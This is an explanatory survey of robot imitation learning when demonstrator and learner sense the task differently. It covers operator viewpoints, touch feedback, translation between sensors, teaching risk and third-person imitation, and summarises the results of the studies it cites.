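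Adding the wrist cameras to the head camera lowered success by 18 per cent on average. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the head camera already showed everything necessary, since the operator had managed with it alone. The wrist cameras were often blocked. They also gave the policy more irrelevant detail to learn from, much as the dashboard light did for the driving network, and the policy had only 125 to 260 demonstrations per task. Giving the learner more cameras is therefore not always a substitute for restricting what the demonstrator sees.

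*ActiveUMI* (2025) applies the same idea to demonstrations that people give without a robot. The system records how the person's headset moves during the task, and the policy learns to move the robot's head the same way.

A robot that searches also needs to remember where it has looked. The policy of Xiong and colleagues receives only the current image, so it may search the same place twice. The Maniformer paper recommends keeping any earlier images the decision depends on.

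### What the restriction costs

Operators work more slowly through a camera, partly because the video and the robot's movements lag behind their own. In a simulated test by the Maniformer team, operators took about 13 seconds to reach a target 2 centimetres across. Adding 200 milliseconds of delay raised this to 26 seconds, because they overshot, waited for the video to catch up and corrected themselves.

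The policy then learns these corrections. When the team replaced 80 per cent of the demonstrations in another task with ones containing pauses and detours, the policy reproduced about 90 per cent of the extra distance and took 29 per cent longer to finish. Looking for the block also makes a demonstration longer, so a filter based only on length might remove the movements that explain the operator's choice. The researchers therefore advise keeping movements that gather information.

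Headsets are also uncomfortable. In Maniformer's tests, operators worked for an average of 62 minutes at an ordinary screen before reporting discomfort, but 19 minutes in a headset. The headset average excludes two sessions, of 3 and 8 minutes, as outliers. Including them would lower it to 16 minutes. A screen can show the same camera images and so restrict what the operator sees just as well, but it makes looking around less natural.

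Much of the discomfort in a headset comes from the delay between turning one's head and seeing the picture change. Xiong and colleagues reduced this delay by building a three-dimensional model of the scene from the camera's latest images. The headset shows a view of this model that changes as soon as the operator's head turns, while the robot's neck catches up. In a study with eight people, this caused much less motion sickness than ordinary video, and six preferred it, but demonstrations took slightly longer and the rougher picture could make delicate work harder.

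### What novices see of the robot's hand

The robot can also look different in the operator's picture than in the learner's input. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues tested this in a simulation where people used hand tracking to make a five-fingered robot hand put a mug in a box. Each of three groups of six novices saw a different picture of the hand. One group saw its real shape, which hides whatever is behind it. Another saw only 11 coloured points at the fingertips and joints. The third saw the same points, but all grey except those on the thumb and index finger.

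Each group of novices made 600 attempts. Those who saw the real shape succeeded 320 times, those who saw all the points in colour 352 times, and those who saw only the thumb and index finger in colour 441 times. The last group also reported the lowest workload. Four experts who saw the real shape succeeded in 360 of 400 attempts.

The researchers then trained each policy on 100 successful demonstrations. Some policies received a dense three-dimensional scan of the scene and the robot's joint positions, and others received the 11 hand points and two points on the mug. The table shows how often the policies put the mug in the box within 400 time steps.

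| What the novice saw | Policy with the scan | Policy with the points |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb and index finger in colour | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| All points in colour | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Real shape of the hand | 47.6% | 56.3% |

Demonstrations from the most successful novices produced the worst policy with one kind of input and the best policy with the other, though only by one percentage point. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that designers should choose the operator's picture and the policy's input together.

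The results don't support a simple rule that the demonstrator and the policy should observe the same thing. Both groups that saw points saw the same points as the policy, but only one group's demonstrations benefited from the match. Demonstrations from people who saw the real hand benefited almost as much when the policy switched to points. The study also tested only one task, and the policies that used points relied on perfect detection of the mug.

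### Force that only one side feels

Restricting the demonstrator works only if the person can still do the task. Plugging in a cable depends on touch once the plug meets the socket and hides it from view. In *PACE*, an October 2026 study from the electronics company Xiaomi, Chen, Xu and colleagues taught a robot to insert a key and four kinds of plug. The operator's control device pushed back with the forces the robot's hand encountered. With this feedback switched off, operators succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time on four of the five tasks, so the researchers could not collect enough demonstrations to train on.

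On the remaining task, inserting a two-pin plug, they could vary the operator's touch feedback and the policy's touch input independently. ACT is a standard policy that plans short sequences of movements. PACE, their own policy, also uses sudden changes in touch to correct the next quarter-second of movement. The table shows successes out of 30.

| Policy | Operator felt the force | Operator did not |
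|---|---|---|
| ACT with cameras only | 4 | not tested |
| ACT with touch added | 17 | 7 |
| PACE | 29 | 21 |

In the first row, the operator felt contact that the policy could not, and the policy usually failed. This gap is only part of the reason, since inserting a plug by sight would be hard however the policy had learned. More training data or a larger model may not be enough to fix this. Across all five tasks, π0, a much larger camera-only policy, succeeded 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for ACT and 91 per cent for PACE.

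The right-hand column shows the opposite gap, where the policy had a touch sensor but the operator had felt nothing. Success fell sharply. A policy can't learn a good response to touch from someone who wasn't responding to it. Without feedback, operators pressed harder, with an average peak force of 16.7 newtons instead of 10.0, and their force varied more between demonstrations.

*HapticWorld* (2026) found the same effect with demonstrations that operators gave in a simulator. When operators could not feel the robot's forces, the number of times the resulting policies succeeded on a real robot, out of 20, fell from 19 to 14 for opening a microwave, from 19 to 5 for wiping a whiteboard, and from 16 to 6 for flipping a box.

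Even operators who feel the overall force lack the detailed touch of a fingertip. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (*The Missing Touch*, 2026) added a small display with 32 moving dots that reproduced the pattern of contact on the robot's finger. Twelve people used it to find one of two adjacent buttons without looking, and ten used it to roll a peg. In both tasks, their movements became more consistent and closer to those they made with their bare finger. A policy trained on demonstrations made with the display succeeded more often and worked faster than one trained on demonstrations made without it.

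According to *FACTR* (2025), policies with a force sensor can still rely too heavily on images and disregard force. A training schedule designed to prevent this improved performance by 40 per cent. A policy that does use force can detect mistakes that the camera images don't show. In *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025), a robot pulled on a drawer, detected no resistance, and went back to grasp the handle again. The version without force data could not do this, but it did better on a nut-assembly task where force mattered little.

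### Recovering a weight that only the operator knew

Sometimes the recording contains evidence of what the operator knew, and the learner can use it. In *Mind the Gap*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a robot sort identical-looking objects that weighed either 50 or 350 grams. The operators knew which objects were heavy, but the policy wasn't given this information and the robot had no force sensor.

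The operator moved a leader arm, and the robot's follower arm tracked its position. A heavy object made the follower lag further below the leader during the lift. Policies that received only camera images and the follower's position sorted at most 28 of 45 objects correctly. A policy that also received the leader's position, and so could compare the two, sorted 48 of 49 correctly. Unlike the hidden block, the weight affects something the policy can observe before it chooses.

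The same comparison can reveal contact. When the arm presses slowly against something rigid, the force is roughly

$$F \approx K\,(x_{\text{leader}} - x_{\text{follower}}),$$

where $x$ is an arm's position and $K$ its effective stiffness. In another task, the operators had a side view of a socket that the plug hid from the robot's cameras. Adding the leader's positions to the policy's input raised its success from 8 to 16 out of 20, because it could better distinguish a plug that had hit the faceplate from one that was sliding in. But $K$ changed by as much as 81 per cent between two poses of the arm, and friction and delay also affect the difference in position, so what a policy learns from it may not carry over to another robot.

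The policy also needs the right amount of history. It could judge weight reliably only with a history of nine time steps, long enough to cover the lift. For the hidden socket, the same history lowered success from 16 to 12 out of 20. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to the policy continuing its past movement instead of responding to the current contact.

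## Cameras, depth sensors and scans: when the two sides use different instruments

An operator who works through the robot's own camera sees what the robot sees, but this does not help when the demonstrations already exist or when the demonstrator's equipment costs too much to put on every robot. In those cases, the demonstrator and the learner sense the same scene with different instruments.

Suppose a colour camera films a person packing crockery into two crates, and the robot that will take over has only a depth sensor, which measures the distance to each point in front of it. If she puts mugs in one crate and plates in the other, the robot can learn the rule, because both instruments capture shape. But it can't learn to separate red mugs from blue mugs of the same shape, because they give the same depth readings. A robot trained to copy her actions would pick a crate for each mug at random.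 One trained to infer her goals would see identical mugs going into both crates and conclude that she doesn't care where a mug goes.

Sorting by shape is a problem of translation, while sorting by colour is a problem of lost information. Let $f_D(s)$ and $f_L(s)$ be the demonstrator's and the learner's readings in state $s$. The learner can copy the demonstrator exactly if there is a policy $\pi_L$ for which

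$$\pi_L(a \mid f_L(s)) = \pi_D(a \mid f_D(s)) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and state } s.$$

No policy based on the learner's readings can match the demonstrator's actions if two states give the learner the same reading but the demonstrator acts differently in them. The learner's instrument can miss other details without harm, as long as it captures everything the demonstrator acts on.

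The loss is often partial. Suppose 80 per cent of the tall mugs are red and 80 per cent of the short ones are blue. A robot that puts every tall mug in the red crate and every short one in the blue crate is right 80 per cent of the time. A clone copies the proportions instead, sending a random 80 per cent of the tall mugs to the red crate and a random 80 per cent of the short ones to the blue crate, so it is right only $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68$ per cent of the time.

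### Shape without colour, and colour without depth

Robots can often pick things up without using colour. *Sim-to-Real Dynamic Object Manipulation on Conveyor Systems via Optimization Path Shaping* (2025) describes two objects on a conveyor belt that have similar colours but need different grips, and a third that looks quite different but needs almost the same grip as one of them. Ignoring colour can even help. In *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), visual disturbances noticeably reduced the performance of a policy that used colour images but did not affect one that used only the shape of the scene.

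A colour image contains many clues to distance, but a depth sensor can't reveal a mug's colour. In *Enhancing Vision-Based Policies with Omni-View and Cross-Modality Knowledge Distillation for Mobile Robots* (2026), the teacher acts on depth images and the student on colour images. Software estimated the teacher's depth images from colour images, so the depth adds no information that those colour images lacked. The robot in *Reading Geometric Anchors* (2026) learns from demonstrations with measured depth, and later predicts depth from its colour camera.

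But estimated distances are less reliable than measured ones. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) compared AI agents that wrote programs to control a robot, with and without a depth sensor. Agents with the sensor scored 17.3 percentage points higher on average. In a toast-making task, an agent without one moved the robot by known amounts to estimate how positions in the image corresponded to positions in the room. But its program pressed the toaster's lever at a fixed height instead of measuring the height, and 36 of its 45 test runs failed at that step.

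One way to translate is to convert every instrument's readings to a common format. *Point Bridge* (2026) represents objects as points in three-dimensional space, which a robot can compute from a stereo camera, a depth sensor or two ordinary cameras, so the same policy works with all three. Trained on real demonstrations, policies that used these points succeeded in 74 of 90 trials, compared with 30 of 90 for policies that used images. The system still relies on colour at the start, when it uses an image and a written instruction to find the right objects.

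A policy can also fail when its sensor does capture what the task needs. In *Point Cloud Matters* (2024), policies with the same type of network succeeded at a hanging task about as often with depth images (79 per cent) as with colour images (86 per cent). When picking up a cube, they succeeded 5 per cent of the time with depth images and 60 per cent with colour images. A depth sensor can measure a cube, so the network probably had trouble using the depth images.

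### A doctor with expensive scans

Cameras and depth sensors have an obvious common format, points in space, but many pairs of instruments don't. The learner then has to work out how to translate between them from paired readings, in which both instruments record the same moment. *Seeing Differently, Acting Similarly* (Cai, Ding and colleagues, 2021) considers what to do when such pairs are scarce. Its example is an AI system that learns to make medical decisions from an expert doctor. The doctor uses expensive CT and MRI scans, but the system should later work with cheaper devices, perhaps ones that didn't exist when the doctor made the decisions. The demonstrations therefore contain no readings from the cheaper devices, and the system can order only a limited number of scans during training.

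Imitation learning in which the demonstrator and learner use different instruments is called heterogeneously observable imitation learning. Assuming that each instrument's reading determines the state, every policy based on scans has exactly one counterpart based on readings from the cheaper instrument.

Their algorithm, IWRE, gets its first pairs from a second policy that also acts on the scans but is less skilled than the doctor. Both instruments record while this policy treats patients, so the cheap readings now come with actions, though these are the weaker policy's actions.

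**Importance weighting** corrects for this. A classifier learns to tell, from the scans, whether a case $x$ (a state together with an action) came from the weaker policy or from the doctor. If $\rho_1(x)$ and $\rho_E(x)$ are the frequencies of that case for the weaker policy and the doctor, the best possible classifier outputs $D(x) = \rho_1(x)/(\rho_1(x)+\rho_E(x))$. The algorithm can then calculate how much each case should count:

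$$\alpha(x) = \frac{\rho_E(x)}{\rho_1(x)} = \frac{1 - D(x)}{D(x)}.$$

Suppose a certain decision makes up 6 per cent of the doctor's cases and 2 per cent of the weaker policy's. The classifier outputs 0.25, so each such case from the weaker policy counts three times. Because the readings come in pairs, the same weight applies to the cheap reading. A second classifier, which has only cheap readings, compares the learner's behaviour with the weighted cases, and the learner earns reward for resembling them.

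Weighting can't help with actions the weaker policy never takes. If the doctor sometimes orders a biopsy but the weaker policy never does, there is no paired case to count more heavily. IWRE therefore adds **rejection and querying**. It trains two models, one using scans and the other using cheap readings, to sort cases into those that both the doctor and the weaker policy produce, those only the doctor produces, and those the doctor never produces. When the cheap-reading model predicts that the learner has reached a case only the doctor produces, the system orders a scan. The scan model checks this prediction, and the cheap-reading model learns from the result. The learner needs only the scan, not the doctor's decision, so the doctor doesn't have to be available.

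Cai and colleagues tested IWRE on three Atari games and five simulated robots. In the games, the expert acted on images of the screen, while the learner had only the 128 bytes of the console's memory. For the robots, each side received a random half of the measurements. IWRE did best on six of the eight tasks. In the games, it also did better than reinforcement learning that used the same memory and had the true score as its reward. Weighting without queries rarely produced a learner better than the weaker policy. Choosing queries at random didn't reliably help either, and made one of the simpler methods worse on three of the robots. Cai and colleagues leave open how many queries a learner needs.

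These tasks don't fit the assumption that each instrument determines the state. Cai and colleagues note that the screen images hold more information than the memory. With the one-legged hopping robot, only the expert's half of the measurements included the body's tilt and only the learner's half included its height, so neither half determines the other. The researchers checked that reinforcement learning worked about equally well with either half, which shows that a good policy exists for the learner, but not that the learner can copy the expert's policy.

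The results therefore suggest that IWRE tolerates some loss of information when the learner's own readings are enough to do the task well. The doctor's case may be harder. If a tumour is visible on an MRI scan but not in the cheap readings, ordering scans during training won't help the system recognise it later.

### Translating between kinds of touch

Research on touch in 2025 and 2026 tests the limits of translation on real robots. *TactX* (Park, Bhadang and colleagues, 2026) uses three fingertip sensors that measure contact in different ways. One uses a small camera to produce an image, one measures magnetic fields and outputs 15 numbers, and one outputs a grid of 192 pressure readings.

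To collect pairs, the researchers put a different sensor on each finger of a gripper and had it grasp ten printed objects about 2,700 times in all. A network for each sensor learned to compress its readings into 16 numbers. Training made the numbers similar when two sensors had touched the same object at the same moment, and required that either sensor's reading could be rebuilt from them. The camera-based sensor and the pressure grid lined up well even without any direct pairs between them, because each had been paired with the magnetic sensor.

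The researchers then trained policies with one sensor and ran them with another, without retraining. The table shows average success over five test settings, which included inserting a plug and wiping a board. The camera-only policies had no touch input.

| Trained with | Used with | Cameras only | Cameras and translated touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based | Magnetic | 26% | 42% |
| Camera-based | Pressure grid | 20% | 31% |
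| Magnetic | Camera-based | 37% | 53% |
| Magnetic | Pressure grid | 8% | 23% |
| Pressure grid | Camera-based | 49% | 77% |
| Pressure grid | Magnetic | 26% | 49% |

Translated touch helped in every direction, raising the average success rate from 27.5 to 45.9 per cent. But policies with the same 16 numbers succeeded 81 per cent of the time when the sensor stayed the same.

Translation errors don't explain all of this drop. Changing the sensor also lowered the success of the camera-only policies, which never used touch, from 63 to 27.5 per cent, probably because the new fingertips gripped or looked slightly different. Park and colleagues suggest that moving from the magnetic sensor to the pressure grid works worst because a policy trained on a coarse signal never learns to use finer detail. This may be part of the reason, but the camera-only policies also did worst in that direction.

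The paired grasps were also simple, with rigid objects held still, and the policies sometimes failed when contact involved sustained sliding. The survey *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026) rates progress as moderate on transfer between touch sensors and limited on transfer between robot hands.

Other projects avoid much of the work of translating between instruments by matching the hardware. In *OSMO* (2025), the person and the robot wear the same touch-sensing glove, and a policy trained only on human demonstrations wiped a surface successfully in 72 per cent of trials. *TouchBridge* (2026) matches cameras and fingertip sensors on both sides. Collecting demonstrations this way was seven times faster than with a robot, and the resulting policies did almost as well. *UniTacHand* (2025) keeps different sensors but maps both sets of readings onto the surface of the same model hand.

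### How much a missing sensor can cost

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) use a quantity they call the teaching risk to gauge how much worse a learner may do when its instrument misses something that matters.

They describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum $r(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, with the weights $w^*$ scaled to length 1. The learner observes only $A\phi(s)$, where each row of the matrix $A$ represents one sensor. A change $v$ in the features is invisible to the learner if $Av = 0$. The teaching risk is

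$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{Av = 0,\ \|v\| \le 1} w^* \cdot v,$$

the most that an invisible change of length 1 can add to the reward. It is 0 if the learner senses everything that affects the reward, and 1 if it senses nothing that does.

Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected total of each feature under policy $\pi$, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the learner finds a policy $\pi_L$ that looks just like the teacher's policy $\pi_T$ through its own sensors. Any difference between $\mu(\pi_T)$ and $\mu(\pi_L)$ is then invisible, so the definition gives

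$$|J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_L)| \le \rho(A; w^*)\,\|\mu(\pi_T) - \mu(\pi_L)\|.$$

A low risk therefore guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as the teacher. Haug and colleagues also prove a looser bound for a learner that matches the teacher only approximately.

Their main example is a row of five cells with rewards in the proportions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Scaling the weights to length 1 makes them −0.63, −0.32, 0, 0.32 and 0.63. An agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. If each sensor detects whether the agent is in one particular cell, the teaching risk is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of the cells without sensors.

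| Cells the learner senses | Squared weights of the other cells | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.45 |

The best policy is to go right and then move back and forth between cells 4 and 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, this earns 3.9 on average. A learner that senses only the middle cell sees the teacher sometimes pass through it once and never come back. But an agent that goes left and moves between cells 1 and 2 passes through the middle cell equally often and earns −3.9, the lowest possible total, so the learner can't tell which of the two to copy. Their average totals differ by 7.8, close to the upper bound of 8.3.

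### Why the best behaviour can be the worst demonstration

A teacher that knows about this limitation can give a safer demonstration. Suppose it goes to the middle and then moves between cells 3 and 4, which earns 1.3. The only other deterministic policy with the same number of visits to the middle cell moves between cells 2 and 3 and earns −1.3. The learner now loses at most 1.3 instead of 3.9. Judged by the worst case, the best behaviour is as bad a demonstration as any, because it leaves the worst possible result open. But the safer demonstration also means the learner can gain at most 1.3. A learner that chose between the two matching policies by coin flip would average zero after either demonstration.

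A learner that infers motives can also misjudge the best behaviour. If its only sensor is in the middle cell, it can suppose that the teacher likes that cell, dislikes it or is indifferent to it. A teacher who liked the cell would keep returning to it, and one who disliked it would never enter it from elsewhere. The actual teacher does neither, so its optimal behaviour looks suboptimal unless the learner decides that it is indifferent. Haug and colleagues prove more generally that, under a technical assumption, whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the best policy looks suboptimal under every reward function the learner can express using its own sensors.

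*Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to learners that have their own constraints. In its example, a star is worth 1 and a plus sign 0.9, but the nearest star is next to something the learner has to avoid. If the teacher demonstrates going to the star, the learner imitates as closely as its constraint allows and earns less than it would have after a different demonstration. A teacher who doesn't know the constraint has to infer it from how the learner responds.

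In self-driving research, adapting the demonstrations to the learner's sensors has produced large gains. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies in a simulator, using a program with perfect information as the expert. They made the expert ignore pedestrians and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view and drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain. The expert also left more room for oncoming cars when turning, because the learner can't judge their speed exactly.

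On routes of about two kilometres, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100, with the same network and amount of data. On routes of about 150 metres, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. Unlike the teacher in the five-cell world, the expert became easier to copy with almost no change in its own scores. Nguyen and colleagues had to write these rules by hand and tested them only with a programmed expert.

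*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) presents a method that automatically finds the information both sides can observe and, like RAIL, lets the teacher act only on that. In one task, the teacher could sense all eight neighbouring squares of a grid, while the student could sense only the three in front of it. Ordinary teachers had no reason to turn and look, and their students succeeded 19 per cent of the time. With the restriction, both teacher and student always succeeded. In a second task, the student's success rate rose from 47 to 98 per cent.

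This works because the shared information is enough for these tasks once the agent turns to look. If the crockery packer had to ignore colour, the robot could copy her perfectly, but she could no longer sort the mugs.

### Choosing which sensor to add

The only complete fix for missing information is to supply it. Haug and colleagues propose adding the available sensor that most reduces the teaching risk, then repeating the calculation. In the five-cell world, a learner that senses only the middle cell should get a sensor in cell 1 or 5, which lowers the risk to 0.77, compared with 0.95 for a sensor in cell 2 or 4.

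In 100 random grid worlds with 70 possible features to add, this rule did much better than choosing features at random. Simulating how the learner would perform with each candidate feature worked slightly better, but took far longer and required knowing how the learner learns. The rule requires knowing the true reward weights, so it suits a teacher who knows what matters but can't communicate it directly.

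The teaching risk can also overstate how badly a learner will do. With sensors in cells 3 and 5, it is still 0.77, but a learner that matches the teacher's visits has to copy the teacher exactly, because no other policy visits cell 5 as often as the best one. Haug and colleagues found that learners often did well at fairly high risk, especially when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones. A learner then needs to know only one good place, even if it is far away.

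How much a sensor helps depends on which others are already in use. With only cameras, the final version of Nguyen and colleagues' driving policy scored 43 on the longer routes. Adding either a laser scanner or radar raised the score to 52, but adding both raised it only to 54, presumably because the two measure much of the same information.

By definition, an extra sensor can never increase teaching risk, because it can only reduce the set of invisible changes. It can still make a policy worse when data is limited. In *Self-Supervised Anchoring of Fingertip Sensing to Proprioception and Proactive Actions* (2026), adding fingertip sensors raised a robot's success at picking up a cup from 11.7 to 61.7 per cent, but on some other tasks the robot succeeded less often than with vision alone. *Active Stereo-Camera Outperforms Multi-Sensor Setup in ACT Imitation Learning for Humanoid Manipulation*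 (2026) compared 14 combinations of sensors and found that a movable pair of cameras often did better than larger sets, and that touch sensors could act as a distraction when there were few demonstrations.

Sometimes the robot can estimate the missing measurement from a signal it already has. *GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) recorded people holding a plastic cup in a glove that measured fingertip force in newtons. The robot hand had no touch sensors, but its motors drew more current when the fingers pressed on something. Sarusi measured the current at each finger position with the hand empty, subtracted it from the current during a grasp, and converted the difference to newtons. The policy could then use this estimate in place of the glove's measurement.

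Policies with and without this force estimate each held the cup in all 25 trials. The typical grip was 1.20 newtons with the estimate and 2.55 without it, since a policy that can't sense force can't detect when its grip is firm enough. The test used one cup in one position, and the grip measurements came from the same motor currents that the policy used, so they are not an independent check. Still, some of the information that seemed lost could be recovered by converting between the two sides' measurements, without adding a sensor to the robot.

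## Watching from another angle or through a blocked view

Two identical cameras can record the same scene differently if they are in different places. Suppose a camera across the counter films a cook sweeping chopped carrots into a bowl on the left of the picture. The robot copying her works from her side of the counter, where the bowl appears on the right. If the robot describes goals by their position in the picture, it concludes that she wants the carrots on the left and sweeps them off the wrong end of the board.

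Both views show everything that matters, so the robot only needs a way to convert between them. It can compute this conversion with geometry if the camera positions have been measured. Third-person imitation is hard when they haven't been measured and nobody has marked which images from the two cameras match.

### Hiding which camera took the picture

*Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) builds on a method that Ho and Ermon published in 2016 for learners that share the demonstrator's view. In that method, a network called a discriminator estimates whether a recording shows the demonstrator or the learner. The learner gets more reward when the discriminator rates its behaviour as more likely to be the demonstrator's. As the learner improves, the discriminator becomes less accurate, until ideally it does no better than chance.

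With two viewpoints, the discriminator can tell the recordings apart by the background alone, and the learner's reward stays low whatever it does. Stadie and colleagues therefore split the discriminator. Its first layers, the feature extractor $F$, reduce each picture to a set of numbers. One classifier uses these numbers to judge whether the behaviour is skilled, and a second uses them to judge which camera took the picture. Both classifiers learn to be as accurate as possible, but the feature extractor learns to help the first and mislead the second. In simplified form, it minimises

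$$L_{\text{skill}}(F) - \lambda\, L_{\text{camera}}(F),$$

where each $L$ is one classifier's error. If $\lambda$ is too small, the features still reveal the camera. If it is too large, they lose the information needed to judge the behaviour.

The demonstrator's camera also has to film an unskilled agent. Otherwise every picture from that camera would show skilled behaviour, and the skill classifier could identify skill just by recognising the camera. The classifier receives two pictures taken four time steps apart, because a single picture doesn't show whether the point is getting closer to its target.

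The experiments used three simple simulations with 50-by-50-pixel images. In the first, a point had to move to a target, and in the second, a two-jointed arm had to reach for one. In both, the camera angles differed by about 40 degrees. In the third, the learner had to balance a pendulum, and only the pole's colour changed. The method learned reasonable behaviour in all three, though it did not do quite as well as a learner with the demonstrator's own view. Hiding the camera was essential for good performance, while the second picture helped only slightly. In the point task, the final reward fell steadily as the angle between the cameras grew.

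Stadie and colleagues also tried moving the camera in the pendulum task, and the method failed. They blame the lack of a target in the picture. Without one, they say, features that no longer revealed the viewpoint contained too little information. A tilted camera makes an upright pole look as if it is leaning, so the pole's angle in the picture, which the learner needs to balance it, may also have revealed the camera's angle.

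### When hiding the camera hides the goal

*Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) shows that removing all information about the camera can also remove information about the goal, even when the goal looks the same from both sides. In its example, a picture contains only which camera took it and whether the agent is at its target. The demonstrator is at the target in 8 of 12 pictures, and the untrained learner in 2 of 12. A picture therefore has a 0.8 probability of coming from the demonstrator's camera if the agent is at the target, and 0.29 if it is elsewhere. A feature that reveals nothing about the camera can't show whether the agent has arrived, so it gives the learner nothing to learn from.

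Footage of an unskilled agent helps only at first. If 36 pictures of failure from the demonstrator's camera are added to the 12 of the demonstrator, each camera shows an agent at the target in one picture out of six, so being at the target no longer reveals which camera took the picture. Once the learner starts to succeed, being at the target reveals the camera again. The method of Stadie and colleagues can still work because $\lambda$ discourages features that reveal the camera but doesn't forbid them.

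Cetin and Celiktutan instead limit how much information the features can carry about the camera. If two cameras are equally common, knowing which one took a picture amounts to one bit, so they set the limit just below one bit. This prevents the discriminator from relying on the camera alone. In the example, knowing whether the agent is at the target provides about 0.2 bits about the camera, well within the limit. They also use recordings in which both agents move at random. Neither agent gets closer to the goal than the other in these recordings, so the features can lose almost all information about the camera without losing information about the goal.

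The table shows their results for a simulated arm that reaches for a target. Random movement scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

| Method | Same view | Camera tilted by 14 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide the camera | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Stadie and colleagues' original program | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Their camera-hiding penalty in the newer network | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Cetin and Celiktutan's limits | 0.97 | 0.89 |

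A tilt of 14 degrees was enough to make a learner that ignored the difference in view perform very badly. The original program did badly even with the same view, so its low score mostly reflects slow training. With five times as much practice, it reached 0.59 under the tilt. The third row is a fairer comparison, and the newer limits still do better there. Much of their advantage came from the random recordings. Without those, their score under the tilt fell to 0.59.

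### Filming from both sides at once

Hiding which camera took a picture does much less harm if both cameras film the same moments, because progress towards the goal is then equal in both sets of pictures. Klein, Weinberger and colleagues (2023), in *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, describe a 2018 method by Sermanet and colleagues that relies on this. It trains features from the same moment to match, as RAIL does for a teacher and a student, so the features keep mainly what both cameras show. The recordings must be exactly synchronised, which rules out most existing footage.

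Another option is to translate one view into the other. *SENSOR* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 system by Sharma and colleagues that turns the demonstrator's pictures into intermediate goals as the learner would see them. Training this system requires demonstrations from both viewpoints. Translation also can't restore what the first camera missed. If the cook's hand hides the blade, the blade's position in the translated picture is a guess.

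A robot can also work with points in three-dimensional space instead of comparing pictures. Point Bridge did this in 2026 to make one policy work with several kinds of camera. If the robot knows where its camera is, it can give the points coordinates that don't depend on the view.

### Choosing where to stand

A learner that can choose its view may not need to convert between views, but it has to know which ones are useful. In an example from Klein and colleagues, a kitchen robot learns to chop vegetables by watching a cook. The side view shows how the knife moves, and the front view shows where the cook's fingers are. A robot that infers motives from the side view alone has no evidence that the cook cares about keeping her fingers safe.

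Klein and colleagues extend Haug and colleagues' work on teaching risk to a robot that picks one view of each demonstration. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features and each view shows some weighted mixture of them. If the views together determine every feature, a learner that matches the demonstrator's averages in each view does as well as the demonstrator.

This guarantee fails when the reward depends on a combination of features. Suppose the cook's knife moves half the time, and her fingers are tucked in only while it moves. The robot watches one demonstration from the side and another from the front. A robot that moves the knife only when the fingers are out, also half the time, matches the averages in both views perfectly. Klein and colleagues prove that a learner can do arbitrarily badly in such cases, even if the views together contain all the information. The guarantee holds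 only if every group of features that matters in combination is visible in a single view.

In experiments on choosing views, an agent collected objects in 100 random grid worlds, where many of the views were nearly duplicates. Three strategies for choosing complementary views did better than random choice for about the first two thirds of the demonstrations, after which random choice caught up with two of them. In a harder test with a robot arm, one view showed everything and five showed nothing. Random choice failed there, and the best strategy favoured views unlike the others. A different strategy worked best in the point task, so the experiments don't show which one to use in general.

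Huang and colleagues let the learner move its camera until its view matches the one in the demonstrations. Their system, SENSOR, has one policy for the body and another for the camera's distance, direction and height. A group of discriminators rewards both policies when the resulting images look like the demonstrations. The system also learns to predict how the images will change, so it can train on predicted images.

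When the camera started in the demonstrator's position, SENSOR earned an average of 890 points, and a similar method with a fixed camera earned 953. Moving the starting position by 10 degrees sideways and 15 degrees in height reduced the fixed-camera method to 112 points, while SENSOR still earned 813. SENSOR earned 862 from a much more distant starting point. The methods of Stadie et al. and Cetin et al. failed in all tests with large differences in view.

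SENSOR was tested on simulated walking and running tasks, with three training runs each. The camera in these tests could move anywhere, whereas a camera on a robot's head can't move to the other side of a counter. SENSOR also assumes that the demonstrator's camera stays still. In 2025, Xiong and colleagues had operators steer a robot's head camera during demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore showed the robot where to look, and the operator's and robot's views matched from the start.

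### A patrol seen through a doorway

If a wall hides most of what the demonstrator does and the learner can't go around it, changing the viewing angle doesn't help. In *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions* by Bogert and Doshi (2014), a robot hides in a room with an open door while two others patrol the corridor outside. The hidden robot has to work out the patrollers' routine and reach a goal without being seen.

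The hidden robot represents each patroller's reward with a few features, such as whether the patroller keeps moving and where it turns round. It uses maximum entropy IRL, which finds feature weights under which the patroller would show each feature as often as it did in the recording. Among the explanations that fit, the method selects the one that assumes the least. The robot then predicts where both patrollers will be at each moment and waits for a gap.

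Bogert and Doshi deal with the wall by counting features only in the part of the corridor the robot can see. This avoids inventing data but leaves little evidence about anything the patrollers do only out of sight.

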